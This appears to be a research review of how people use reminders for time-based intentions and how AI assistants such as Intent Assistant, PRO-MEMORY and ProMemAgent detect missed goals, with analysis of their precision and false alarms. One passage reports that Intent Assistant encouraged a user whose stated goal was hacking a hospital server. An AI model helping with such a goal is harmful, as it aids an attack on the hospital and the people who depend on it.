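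When people intend to do something at a set time, researchers can count how often they check the clock. In *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, Pei-Chun Tsai and Sam Gilbert had people judge whether each letter on a screen matched the one two places earlier. Every so often the task paused and they were instructed to press the space bar at a set time, 10, 20 or 30 seconds later. A press counted if it came within two seconds of that time. In the second of two experiments, 48 participants could see the clock only by pressing a key, which showed it for two seconds.

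People who checked the clock more often were also on time more often (correlation 0.48). When they had to rely on memory, they checked most in the last few seconds before the press was due. When they could set a reminder, which made the clock flash red at the right moment, this pattern disappeared, probably because they were waiting for the flash.

The number of checks alone is a poor measure of how well someone keeps track of time, since a person with a good sense of time can check once, at the right moment. In Guo's experiment with the one-minute timer, people who had lost the timer checked about as often as everyone else but were on time less often. Laera, Zuber and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Time-Based Prospective Memory*, therefore measured both how often 2,079 people checked and how they spread their checks over the wait. Both were related to accuracy and confidence.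 In a smaller comparison, older adults who were more aware of their own memory checked more and did better, while younger adults' checking was less closely related to this awareness. These are correlations, so they don't show that awareness makes people check more.

Counting how often people check the time works only if they have to do something to see it. A phone could record how often its owner wakes the screen, but not whether they were checking the time or looking for messages.

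Slower answers on the ongoing task are the traditional sign of watching, but watching does not always slow people down. Tsai and Gilbert compared the people with a hidden clock with another 48 who could always see it. The two groups pressed the space bar on time about equally often, but those with the hidden clock did worse on the letters. Being able to set reminders made the hidden-clock group's letter judgements more accurate but no faster, so a researcher who looked only at speed would have concluded that reminders freed no attention. Speed is also hard to use as a measure outside the laboratory, because each of these participants made more than 2,000 letter judgements, and people do nothing comparable in an ordinary afternoon that a researcher could time.

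Ball and colleagues used an eye tracker to record older and younger adults' glances at a reminder. Glances show that people are using the reminder, but not why. Someone who looks often may be careful or may have learned the intention badly. This measure doesn't work for alarms, because there is nothing to look at until the alarm rings.

Of these measures, only thought probes, the interruptions that Dupre and Ball used, pick up thoughts of the intention itself. But they detect only what a person is aware of at that moment, and asking about the intention may bring it back to mind, so experimenters can't ask very often.

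### Whether people stop thinking about what they hand over

Dupre, Peper and Ball (2023), in *The role of offloading intentions on future-oriented thinking*, measured this before the intention was due. Participants did two blocks of lexical decision (judging whether a string of letters is a word) and had to respond to target words only in the second block. In half of the conditions, a reminder appeared at the top of the screen during that block. The first experiment also included target words in the first block, where they required no special response. If the intention is still active in memory, these words should interfere with the lexical decision. Two further experiments used thought probes.

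Reminders improved performance in the second block but did not reduce the interference or the thoughts in the first. The researchers conclude that intentions people hand over stay as active as those they keep, at least until it is time to act on them.

This seems to conflict with Dupre and Ball's later finding that people who trusted their reminders thought about the intention less. But in the 2023 experiments, both measurements came before the block in which the reminder appeared, and in the later experiment the difference emerged only after people had used the reminders for a session. People may need to see a reminder work before they think less about the intention.

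If so, people should think less about an intention once they have set an alarm on their own phone, which they have had years to learn to trust. *Between Alarms and Scheduling* supports this. Its 152 students had to email the researchers at 7 p.m. two days later, and afterwards estimated how often they had thought about the study. The average was 5.8 times for those relying on memory, 3.5 for those with a reminder and 2.6 for those who had scheduled the email.

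These are estimates made after two days, and the researchers removed ten extreme answers, so the exact numbers mean little. The results for the email itself are clearer. Only 37% of the students relying on memory sent it on time, compared with 84% of those with a reminder. Thinking about an errand more often doesn't help much unless people also think of it when it has to be done.

Brain imaging suggests that a reminder may relieve people of some parts of an intention but not others. Landsiedel and Gilbert (2015), in *Creating external reminders for delayed intentions*, scanned people during a short delay. In one condition people had to set an external reminder for an intention, in another they had to rely on memory, and in a control condition they had no intention to hold.

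Near the front of the brain, holding an intention raises activity in an outer (lateral) area and lowers it in an inner (medial) area. But earlier work had shown that patterns of activity in the inner area carry information about exactly what the person intends to do. When people set a reminder, activity in the inner area fell less, while the rise in the outer area stayed the same. Gilbert and colleagues interpret this to mean that people no longer need to store the content of the intention but stay ready to do something.

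That interpretation depends on the roles that earlier studies assigned to the two areas, and the scan does not show what participants were thinking. It may also depend on the kind of reminder. In Gilbert's circle task, participants with a reminder still have to stay ready to deal with the circle when its turn comes. Someone who has set an alarm for half past five does not, and none of these studies scanned people while they waited for an alarm.

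### Judging one's own memory

To measure metacognitive monitoring, researchers ask people how often they expect to remember, or think they remembered, and compare the answer with how often they did:

Metacognitive bias = confidence − actual accuracy

In their first experiment, Tsai and Gilbert asked 52 people to predict what percentage of intentions they would carry out unaided at each delay, and asked again at the end how they had done. Confidence is the average of the two answers. The clock was always visible in this experiment. The table shows the results in percentages, with the bias in percentage points. A negative bias means that people are underconfident.

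| Delay | Confidence | First press on time | Bias | Any press on time | Bias by this score | Intentions given a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 74.1 | 82.7 | −8.6 | 87.2 | −13.1 | 39.7 |
| 20 seconds | 71.3 | 72.3 | −1.0 | 86.7 | −15.4 | 52.1 |
| 30 seconds | 64.0 | 62.7 | +1.3 | 85.4 | −21.4 | 58.0 |

Tsai and Gilbert calculated the bias from the first press after each instruction. By that measure, people were underconfident at 10 seconds and about right at 20 and 30. But many people pressed the space bar too early and then again at the right time, especially after long delays. If any press at the right time counts, accuracy hardly falls with delay, and people become more underconfident the longer they wait.

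Either score can be defended. Someone who keeps pressing until it works has not remembered the time. But nobody had told these participants that only the first press counted, and the clock flashed green whenever they pressed within the window, so they may have thought they were doing well. In the second experiment, the researchers told people to press only once. People were then underconfident by about 9 points with the clock visible and about 14 with it hidden, and the delay made no reliable difference. So the apparent improvement in self-knowledge at longer delays in the first experiment probably came from the scoring.

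As the delay grew longer, confidence fell and reminder use rose from 39.7% to 58.0%. The delay could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that doubt made people set reminders. Tsai and Gilbert therefore measured how steeply each person's confidence and reminder use changed with delay. People whose confidence fell more steeply tended to increase their reminder use more steeply (correlation −0.25), although the fall in a person's confidence did not match the fall in their accuracy. In the second experiment, the relationship was stronger among people who could not see the clock (−0.53) and too weak to be sure of among people who could (−0.21).

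Comparing one person with another gave a different result. In the first experiment, people with low confidence set no more reminders overall than people with high confidence (−0.08). A relationship appeared when the researchers left out ten people who had set at most one reminder, but the second experiment, which excluded anyone who never set a reminder, did not confirm it. More confident people were more accurate when unaided, so participants seem to have known something about how good their memories were without using it to decide how many reminders to set. In the circle experiments, by contrast, less confident people generally did set more.

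An average also doesn't show whether people know *which* intentions they will forget. Someone who expects to remember six of ten errands and does remember six has a bias of zero, but that doesn't help them decide where to set alarms if they can't tell which four they will forget. For choosing what to hand over, the ability to tell them apart matters more than the bias. Researchers measure this ability by asking for a prediction for each intention and correlating the predictions with the results. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rank the intentions perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

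### The laboratory and daily life

People mostly underestimate how well they will do in these laboratory tasks. Chiu and Gilbert found this whether people had two, four or six circles to remember. In daily life, young adults seem to overestimate how well they will do.

In *Laboratory vs. Naturalistic Prospective Memory Task Predictions*, Cauvin, Moulin and colleagues tested the same students in the laboratory and in daily life. In the laboratory, the students learned 15 pairs of words and then did a lexical decision task, during which they had to press a white key whenever the first word of a pair came up and then type the second. In daily life, they had to text the experimenter seven times over several days, at times they had chosen themselves, with a particular word in each message. A message counted as on time if it came within six minutes of the chosen time. Half of the 87 students predicted,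 for each item, how likely they were to remember to act and to remember the word, as two separate ratings.

The table shows their results along with those for the scheduled email, again in percentages.

| What people had to do | Predicted | Actual | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: press the key for the right words | 52.4 | 65.1 | −12.7 |
| Laboratory: remember the paired word | 44.0 | 63.2 | −19.2 |
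| Daily life: send the message on time | 55.9 | 34.8 | +21.1 |
| Daily life: send the right word | 66.7 | 81.1 | −14.4 |
| Daily life: send the email, relying on memory | 64.5 | 37 | +27.5 |
| Daily life: send the email, with a reminder | 88.9 | 84 | +4.9 |
| Daily life: have the scheduled email go out | 92.7 | 92 | +0.7 |

In daily life, the students were overconfident about remembering to act at the right time, but they underestimated their memory for the words in both settings. They also could not predict which messages they would send on time. The correlation between their predictions and the results was 0.02 for sending messages on time and 0.40 for remembering the words in them.

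Cauvin and colleagues offer a good explanation for this difference. People can check whether they have learned a word by trying to recall it, but they can't test in advance whether they will remember to send a text message at ten past three on Thursday. The researchers also suggest that people picture themselves at their best and leave out the unexpected events that get in the way.

The students predicted almost the same success in both settings, 52% and 56%, although they did nearly twice as well in one as in the other. They may have given a middling answer to a question they couldn't judge, rather than being pessimistic about laboratories and optimistic about daily life. The tasks also differed in more than the setting, since the laboratory cues were words and the laboratory intentions lasted minutes, not days.

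The wording of the question matters here as well. For the messages, the researchers asked students how likely they were to send one on, say, Monday afternoon, but counted a message seven minutes late as a failure. On average, students sent three or four of the seven messages late, so if late messages counted as successes, these students too would look underconfident. But they had agreed to exact times and probably understood what the researchers wanted. The email study is still better evidence on this point, because the question named 7 p.m. and the researchers allowed 15 minutes either way. Young adults are probably overconfident about acting on time in daily life, but it is less clear that they are overconfident about remembering at all.

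Other studies found similar results. In a 1990 experiment by Devolder, Brigham and Pressley, people had to phone the experimenter at set times over four weeks, and the young adults overestimated how well they would do. Scarampi, Cauvin and colleagues (2024), in *Age- and task-setting-related performance predictions in prospective memory*, found that both younger and older adults were overconfident in daily life, the younger ones much more so. That could help explain why older adults often do better than younger ones in daily life but worse in the laboratory, since people who expect to forget have a reason to plan.

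Laboratory results for older people are different again. In another study, led by Cauvin, younger adults predicted fairly accurately how often they would remember to act, while older adults were overconfident, as they were in Scarampi and Gilbert's circle experiment. So it isn't safe to call an age group over- or underconfident without naming the task.

These findings are another reason not to assume that people overuse reminders in daily life as they do in the circle task. Young adults who trust their memory too much for tasks like sending an email on Thursday may well set too few reminders.

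### Is confidence general or specific?

If people had one level of confidence that applied to everything, an assistant could ask a user a few questions about their memory and use the answers for all their errands. *Intention offloading* (Sachdeva and Gilbert, 2024) tested part of this idea with 138 people. They did the version of the circle task in which using reminders meant giving up points. They also did two visual tasks, such as judging which of two grids had more filled squares, and rated their confidence in each answer. The computer made the visual tasks harder after correct answers and easier after errors, so that everyone got about 70% right. Differences in confidence should therefore have reflected how people felt about their performance rather than how good it was.

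People who were less confident about the squares set more reminders for the circles, which fits an earlier experiment by Gilbert and suggests a general kind of confidence. But confidence about the squares was unrelated to reminder bias. Sachdeva and Gilbert found that this was because confidence in the visual tasks still reflected real differences in ability, even with accuracy held level. People with less ability needed more reminders, so setting more of them was partly sensible. Sachdeva and Gilbert conclude that both general and task-specific confidence affect people's use of reminders.

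Evidence about people's habits is similarly mixed. Gilbert and colleagues report that people who set many reminders in one version of the circle task also set many in others, but their bias in one version did not predict their bias in another. In a separate study, people's use of reminders had no detectable relationship with how much they relied on the screen when copying a pattern. An assistant would therefore do better to ask "Will you remember to ring the pharmacy today?" than "Do you have a good memory?", though Cauvin and colleagues' results suggest that even the answer to the specific question may be close to a guess.

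### Noticing a missed goal

The natural measure for missed goals is the time between a lapse and the moment the person realises it, which the diary study *I forgot that I forgot* used. An experimenter who set the task already knows when it was due, and only needs to find out when the person noticed.

The text messages in Cauvin and colleagues' study come close to this. On average, the students sent about two and a half messages on time and three and a half late, and never sent the remaining one. So they caught most of their lapses themselves. The researchers do not report how late the messages were, but phones record when each message is sent, so future studies of this kind could easily measure the delay.

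The average delay can mislead because it leaves out missed actions that people never notice. Suppose two groups each miss ten calls. The first group notices five after one hour and never notices the rest, while the second notices five after one hour and the other five after five hours. The average delay is one hour in the first group and three hours in the second, even though the second group noticed twice as many missed calls. The share of missed actions that people notice within a fixed time, such as before the pharmacy closes, is a better measure.

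Even a well-measured delay doesn't show whether someone noticed late or gave the task low priority. A student who remembers at three o'clock but is in a lecture will also send a late message. Researchers have to ask when the person first thought of it, and the answers may be vague. They should also record whether software alerted the person to a missed call, because a short delay would then show how quickly the software detected the call.

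### Before, during and after

To find out whether relying on reminders changes how people judge their own memory, an experimenter would have to ask them before, during and after they use reminders. None of these experiments asked at all three points. Tsai and Gilbert asked before and after, but they alternated blocks with and without reminders and averaged the two answers. In 2015 Gilbert asked people before and during a phase with optional reminders, but did not follow it with an unaided phase. The students in *Between Alarms and Scheduling* gave a single rating.

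Confidence ratings also depend on what the question refers to. Students with a reminder were much more confident about the email than those without, and rightly, because they were much more likely to send it. This difference in confidence wasn't a change in how they saw their memory. The researchers point out that people who had scheduled the email were rating their trust in the software. Confidence and success had a correlation of 0.44 across the whole study, but this figure combines all three groups, so it may show only that people knew whether they had help.

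It would be better to ask people who have a reminder how likely they would be to act without it. The experimenter could then take the reminder away, as Fellers did, and see whether they were right. Studies need to report both the prediction and the actual performance, because the bias (the gap between them) can change while the prediction stays the same. Fellers's students responded to 24% of the words after losing a reminder and 39% if they had never had one. If both groups had predicted 40%, an invented figure, the first would have been overconfident by 16 points and the second by 1, only because the first group performed worse.

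Testing people's memory may change how they rate it. Scarampi and Kliegel, in *Metacognition for prospective memory performance in younger and older adults*, found that people rated their memory lower and reported more failures when they did a prospective memory task before the questionnaires rather than after. Someone whose self-rating falls after a month with reminders may only be reacting to the test. Researchers would need a comparison group who answered the same questions at the same times but had no reminders.

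Earlier studies found that asking people to predict how well they would remember an intention also improved their memory, perhaps because the question reminded them of the intention. Cauvin and colleagues avoided naming the exact cue, for example by asking about "a vehicle" when the word was *train*, and found that making predictions did not affect performance.

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant either. The scheduled email comes closest, since the software did everything, but the students had set it up themselves and knew exactly what it would do. People whose assistant picks errands out of their messages know less about what it will do. After a year in which few errands went wrong, they may credit their own memory with some of the assistant's work, or may think their memory is worse than it is because they never see it succeed. Asking people to estimate their scores on problems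 they had solved with a chatbot would not settle this, because they can look at the answers, while someone who has forgotten an errand has nothing to check.

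## How an assistant detects a missed goal

An assistant can catch a forgotten errand in time only if it has a record of what the user meant to do and evidence of what they are doing. It must also judge whether the difference is worth an interruption.

Three systems from 2026 detect missed goals differently. Intent Assistant compares the user's screen with a goal the user has just typed in. PRO-MEMORY keeps a list of things to do later and checks whether it is time for each one. ProMemAgent tries to infer what the user needs to do, even if they never mentioned it.

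### Checking the screen against a stated goal

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Intent Assistant, a Mac application that tries to keep people on their stated task. A session starts when the user types an intention. Many people type something as vague as "study", so a large language model asks two short questions, such as which subject they will study and which websites or books they will use, which the user can skip. The model then uses the answers to write ten descriptions of what the user might do. For someone who wants to buy a jacket, these might include comparing prices and watching a jacket review on YouTube.

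Every two seconds, the application takes a screenshot and records which program is in front and, if it is a browser, the web address. The language model compares these with the intention and gives a distraction score from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (completely unrelated). A score of 0.5 or more counts as off-task.

Because the model processes what is on the screen, it can distinguish a YouTube lecture from a video unrelated to the user's work, which a program that blocks whole websites can't do. The same method works when the user's goal is to rest, in which case opening a work messenger counts as a distraction. But the software doesn't evaluate the goal itself, and Choi and colleagues found that it encouraged a user whose stated intention was to hack into a hospital server.

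The model scores in steps of 0.2, so in practice the dividing line is between 0.4 ("somewhat relevant") and 0.6 ("somewhat irrelevant"). Its instructions assign 0.6 to screens such as a browser's start page or a search for a file on the computer, which people often see while on task. The application therefore sends a notification only when the change has lasted four seconds, so someone who opens a new tab and quickly types an address doesn't get one.

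The notification is a polite invitation to return to the task. If the user stays off-task, the application repeats it every 30 seconds, and when they return it shows a message of praise. The user can mark any notification as correct or incorrect. If they mark one incorrect, the language model infers how the activity might have served the goal and adds a note to its own instructions, for example to give searches for lecture videos a lower score. The application keeps these notes for at most a day.

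### Missed lapses and false alarms

An assistant like this can make two kinds of error. It can miss a lapse, staying silent when the user has strayed or forgotten, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Making it more sensitive usually reduces missed lapses and increases false alarms. Researchers use three measures to describe these errors:

Recall = lapses flagged ÷ all lapses

Precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

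False-alarm rate = needless alerts ÷ all moments when nothing is wrong

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false-alarm rate is the chance that an alert goes off at a moment when no goal has been missed. Precision is the chance that an alert is right, which matters more to a user deciding whether to take it seriously.

Choi and colleagues built a test set called IntentionBench to measure these errors. Two of them carried out 50 tasks, such as planning a winter trip, while software captured the screen every second. They then cut the recordings into pieces and shuffled pieces from pairs of recordings together, producing 350 mixed sessions, about 77 hours in all. The goal for each session came from one of its two recordings, so pieces of that recording counted as on-task and pieces of the other as off-task. The table shows how Intent Assistant did with and without its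 opening questions and the user's corrections.

| Opening questions | Corrections | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80.5% | 89.7% | 62.9% |
| Yes | No | 87.1% | 94.9% | 74.8% |
| No | Yes | 84.5% | 95.9% | 67.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 87.8% | 95.9% | 75.5% |

The opening questions helped most, and corrections added less than one percentage point of accuracy. Even that gain is probably inflated, because no users took part and a program corrected every false alarm as soon as it occurred. Real users would not do that, and Choi and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. The accuracy with opening questions alone is therefore a better guide to what a user can expect.

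The test is easier than real life in one respect, because the off-task pieces come from a different task. It leaves out people who work in several windows at once, scroll endlessly or daydream in front of the right document. It is harder in other respects, because Choi and colleagues withheld the program names and web addresses that the real application uses, and because their labels are strict. For example, they count watching e-sports as a distraction from studying how people interact with computers, although a student might be analysing the game's interface.

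### Why alerts are less reliable when lapses are rare

IntentionBench also contains far more distraction than most people's working days. Its accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out how much. Suppose a proportion *p* of the screenshots are off-task. With the opening questions alone, the software misses 25.2% of these, so missed lapses make up 0.252*p* of all screenshots. At 94.9% precision there are about 0.054 false alarms for every correct alert, and correct alerts make up 0.748*p*, so false alarms make up about 0.040*p*. The software is wrong on 12.9% of screenshots altogether:

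0.252*p* + 0.040*p* = 0.129, so *p* ≈ 0.44

About 44% of the screenshots are therefore off-task. False alarms make up about 1.8% of all screenshots, or about 3.2% of the on-task ones.

In daily use, Intent Assistant scored users as off-task only 10.4% of the time. The table shows how it would classify 1,000 screenshots if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. The last row is for a much rarer kind of lapse.

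| Share of screenshots off-task | Lapses flagged | Lapses missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (IntentionBench) | 330 | 111 | 18 | 95% |
| 10.4% (daily use) | 78 | 26 | 28 | 73% |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 31 | 19% |

The software performs equally well in all three rows. Precision falls because there are fewer lapses to catch and more ordinary moments that could trigger a false alarm. To get back to 95% precision in daily use, Intent Assistant would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 3.2% to about 0.5% without missing more lapses.

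This calculation counts screenshots rather than the notifications users receive. The four-second wait filters out brief mistakes, which should make notifications more reliable than judgments of single screenshots. But if the model misjudges a page that the user spends five minutes reading, it will probably keep misjudging it, and the user will get a notification every 30 seconds.

Users rated 111 of 161 notifications correct, or 69%, which is close to the 73%. The agreement is only rough evidence, because the ratings came from 19 people in 90 sessions, who may have been quicker to rate notifications that surprised or annoyed them. They could also rate praise, not just nudges. The ratings can't reveal missed lapses, because users could rate only the notifications they received.

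Three of the researchers also labelled 1,320 screenshots from the users' computers, and Intent Assistant matched their labels 89.9% of the time, a higher figure than on IntentionBench. But if users are off-task 10.4% of the time, software that never flagged anything would be right 89.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy is more informative. It averages the software's accuracy on off-task and on-task screenshots, so software that never flagged anything would score 50%. Intent Assistant scored 81.5% on the users' screenshots and 86.5% on IntentionBench, so it detects real lapses, but somewhat less well than in the test.

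Choi and colleagues say that most of the labelled screenshots were on-task, but not what share were off-task. If a tenth were off-task, the two scores imply that Intent Assistant caught about 71% of lapses and raised false alarms at about 8% of on-task moments, so only half of its alerts were right. If a fifth were off-task, about four fifths of its alerts were right. The 73% is a plausible middle estimate, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. The system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so the same design could probably do better now, though its alerts would still be least reliable where lapses are rarest.

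How often an alert has to be right depends on what is at stake. By the same reasoning as for reminders, an alert is worth sending when

precision × value of catching the lapse > (1 − precision) × cost of a needless interruption

Suppose, as before, that missing the pharmacy call means a two-hour trip, and that a needless alert takes up one minute of the user's time. An alert that is right one time in five is then well worth sending. Nudges about distraction need to be right much more often, because someone who drifts from a report to a video may lose only a few minutes, while a false alarm could break their concentration. The formula doesn't account for changes in trust. People may stop reading alerts that are usually wrong, and then miss the one about the pharmacy.

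### Keeping a goal until the moment to act

Intent Assistant only handles what the user means to be doing right now. If the user has typed "write the report", it would not remind them of a trip to the pharmacy planned for half past five. It might treat looking up the pharmacy's number as a distraction.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, designed PRO-MEMORY to handle goals that become due later. It is for AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. An agent that searches its notes for anything relevant might share the slides too early, when a discussion about revisions comes up, instead of waiting for the approval notice.

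The software borrows its four steps from a psychological account of how people carry out intentions:

1. *Formation.* The software reads each new message or event and records any goal that the user has stated or clearly has. The record contains the goal, the condition for acting on it, whether it is a one-off or recurring, and references to the messages that support it. If the user gave no condition, the software leaves this blank.
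2. *Maintenance.* The goal stays on the list even if nobody mentions it again. If the user moves the deadline, the software adds the new message to the evidence and keeps the original record.
3. *Initiation.* When something new happens, the software picks out the goals it might affect, rereads the evidence for each and compares it with the new event. It then chooses to act, to look up a missing fact such as the time, or to wait. It can also conclude that the user has already achieved the goal or dropped it.
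4. *Enactment.* The agent may already have other things to do, so the software fits the new action in with those. A final check can cancel the action but can't add another. Once the agent has acted on a one-off goal, the software removes it from the list.

The software records the goal but decides what to do only when the moment comes, so it can take account of anything that has changed in the meantime, such as new access to another app.

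Removing a goal after acting makes sense if the agent does the job itself, but less sense if it only reminds the user. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that taking an action does not prove that the user's goal is complete. If the action is to remind the user to phone the pharmacy, PRO-MEMORY would send the reminder at the right moment and remove the goal, so it would not detect that the user silenced the reminder and forgot to call. To detect the missed call, an assistant would need to keep the goal until it had evidence of the call or the user dropped the plan.

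Bei and colleagues tested the software on PM-Bench, a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step the agent reads about an event and chooses from a menu of tasks. It has to do each task at the right time without a prompt, and some tasks are rescheduled or cancelled. Some cues are visible only if the agent chooses to check the clock or the calendar, much like the jobs in other rooms of Loft and colleagues' computerised household.

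An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without added memory did 43% of the tasks on time and took 18 needless actions. With PRO-MEMORY, it did 70% on time and took 8 needless actions. The strongest rival, in which a second agent watches the first and passes it reminders, did 64% on time and took 7 needless actions. One task was an insurance call that the user later cancelled. PRO-MEMORY dropped the call, while two other memory systems proposed making it too early, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation.

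PRO-MEMORY beat the strongest rival with four of the five models. Part of its lead came from an optional feature that learns after each simulated day from feedback the other systems did not receive. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 100 that is high only if both are high. Averaged over three models, PRO-MEMORY's F1 lead was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without it. That is a small advantage, though both systems did far better than an agent with no added memory.

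A second test, ProactiveBench, gives the agent no stated goals. The agent follows 12 recorded sessions of coding and writing, with 233 events in all, and decides after each event whether to offer help. Another AI model plays the user and accepts or rejects each offer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PRO-MEMORY missed 6% of the occasions when the simulated user wanted help, but the simulated user rejected 39% of its offers. With the other models, the rejection rate was between 32% and 44%. Real people might accept more or fewer offers than the simulated user did.

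Bei and colleagues report a "false-alarm rate" for both tests but define it differently for each. On PM-Bench it is the number of needless actions divided by the number of steps, and on ProactiveBench it is the share of offers that the simulated user rejected. Neither definition matches the one used for Intent Assistant. PRO-MEMORY's rates of 10% on PM-Bench and 39% on ProactiveBench therefore don't show that it interrupts people four times as often on ProactiveBench.

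### Working out goals that nobody stated

People have many intentions they never put into words. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, give the example of someone who runs out of oat milk and later walks past a grocery store. Their software is meant to connect the two events using speech, phone notifications and video from smart glasses.

The software first turns each moment into a written description. A language model then extracts up to three facts from the description and, for each one, predicts up to two future situations in which it might matter. For the oat milk, one such situation could be that the user is near a grocery store. An ordinary search for similar moments would probably fail here, because a kitchen at breakfast and a shop in the evening have little in common. The predicted situation links the two, much like the specific cues that help people remember their own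 intentions.

The software also checks whether each new moment changes an earlier fact, for example because a flatmate has bought more oat milk, and links the two if it does. At each moment, it retrieves eight past moments through the imagined situations and their links, and two more because they resemble the present one. A second, fairly small model then decides whether to speak. It should speak only if the need actually arose, is still unresolved and is something the user can act on now.

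To test this, Xu and colleagues wrote 250 scenarios, partly with the help of language models, and made four versions of each. The assistant should speak in only one version. In the other three, the need never arose, something had already resolved it, or the user had no opportunity to act. Each of the 1,000 versions is a timeline of 200 moments, with an average of about 115 moments between the need and the chance to act on it. The researchers used 600 timelines for training and 400 for testing, so the assistant should stay silent in 300 of the test timelines.

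ProMemAgent intervened in 13 of those 300 timelines and detected two thirds of the needs in the other 100. The table compares it with GPT-5.4, a much larger model that read the whole timeline, and with a version of ProMemAgent that could not link facts to later changes.

| System | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMemAgent | 66.7% | 4.3% | 75.2 |
| ProMemAgent without links | 66.7% | 14.7% | 65.9 |
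| GPT-5.4 with the whole timeline | 77.2% | 24.0% | 65.5 |

GPT-5.4 caught more needs than ProMemAgent but raised more than five times as many false alarms, so ProMemAgent had the higher F1 score. A user who cared much more about missed errands than about interruptions might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4. Without the links, ProMemAgent caught as many needs as it did with them but raised more than three times as many false alarms, probably because it kept bringing up needs that someone had already dealt with.

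A quarter of the test timelines called for an alert, far more than in ordinary life. If only one moment in a hundred called for one, and the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 13% of ProMemAgent's alerts would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Xu and colleagues designed the silent versions to resemble real occasions for help. Most moments in a day, such as brushing one's teeth, would be less likely to trigger a false alert. But in the test the software decides only at the end of each timeline, whereas software that runs all day decides constantly and has many more chances to be wrong.

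The main test also gives the software clean written descriptions of each moment. When Xu and colleagues paired 500 of the timelines with real video and with audio, some of it computer-generated, ProMemAgent's F1 score fell from 75.2 to 65.5. With these recordings, it caught 58.5% of the needs, and about three quarters of its alerts were right. The researchers have not yet tested it on continuous recordings of someone's day.

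### What consumer assistants do

Assistants on sale in late 2026 store users' goals and message them unprompted. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that turns a user's goal into a plan and keeps working on it after the user closes the app. It returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email. Muse also makes suggestions based on details the user has mentioned only once. Users choose which apps it can connect to and, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, can adjust how proactive it is.

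Muse also shows users a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Someone who wondered whether it had picked up a remark about the pharmacy could check there, but they would have to remember to look.

OpenAI's equivalent is called a dot. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's September launch announcement, describes an agent that runs around the clock on its own cloud computer. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps. On 2 December, OpenAI made dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide.

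OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples of what a dot can do. It can notice that an internet bill has gone up, or that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and start a refund request once the user approves. It can also spot a scheduling conflict at an event the user is organising. In these examples the software monitors bills, prices and schedules, not whether the user has done what they meant to do.

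Muse and dots could probably do some of this too, if the user connected the right apps and the agents knew about the errand. Xu and colleagues point out that both still largely rely on users to state their goals.

According to their makers, Muse and dots learn about the user from conversations and connected apps, and work on computers in the cloud. Intent Assistant, a research prototype with public code, needs to see the user's screen. Meta says Muse is coming to its AI glasses, which would bring it closer to what Xu and colleagues tested, since they recorded their video with Meta's glasses. Meta's announcement doesn't report how often Muse interrupts people needlessly or fails to alert them when it should, so users can't yet compare it with the research systems.

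## Testing a watching assistant in daily use

An assistant can detect most lapses and still fail to help, because people may ignore its alerts or find them more distracting than the lapses. Choi and colleagues therefore also tested Intent Assistant on people's own computers. The assistant compares the screen with a goal the user has typed in. The participants were students and job seekers who owned a MacBook and reported at least moderate trouble with distraction. Of the 24 who started, 22 finished, all aged 19 to 39.

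Each participant spent a week with Intent Assistant and a week with each of two other programs, in random order. One was a simple reminder program that asked for an intention at the start of each session, showed it in the status bar and repeated it every 25 minutes, whatever the person was doing. The other only recorded the screen. The researchers gave the programs colour names to hide which was which, but they had told participants that one of the three included an AI assistant.

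| Measure | Logging only | Simple reminder | Intent Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off-task, estimated by a language model | not measured | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| How well activity matched the intention (1–5, rated after each session) | not measured | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Focus over the past week (1–5) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Support in acting on intentions (1–5) | 2.75 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| Freedom from disruption to work (1–5) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

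Participants ran the programs for an average of 2.9 hours a day. Over that time, they were off-task for about 18 minutes with the assistant (10.4%) and 29 minutes with the simple reminder (16.6%), a difference of roughly 11 minutes a day. The assistant's advantage in focus is less certain. The difference of 0.40 points only just reached statistical significance, and the confidence interval Choi and colleagues report, from −0.08 to 0.88, includes zero. The two programs were too close to distinguish on support.

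Intent Assistant was clearly the most disruptive of the three tools. In interviews, nine of the 22 participants complained that it interrupted or burdened them, compared with two for the simple reminder and none for the logging program. Some were also tired of answering its questions at the start of every session.

Privacy was the other main worry, since the program sends screenshots to a language model in the cloud. One participant turned it off when making payments. Another was uneasy when it told them not to get distracted during a chat, because it had evidently recognised the conversation. Choi and colleagues write that about half of the participants were concerned about privacy, but they counted only five interviewees who spoke negatively about it and twelve who spoke positively. Even five is a lot in a group that had volunteered to have their screens recorded.

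### What the measures can show

The language model that decided when to nudge people also estimated how much time they spent off-task. This could favour the assistant, because in the assistant's week the model also had people's answers to the opening questions, while in the reminder week it had only the intention they had typed.

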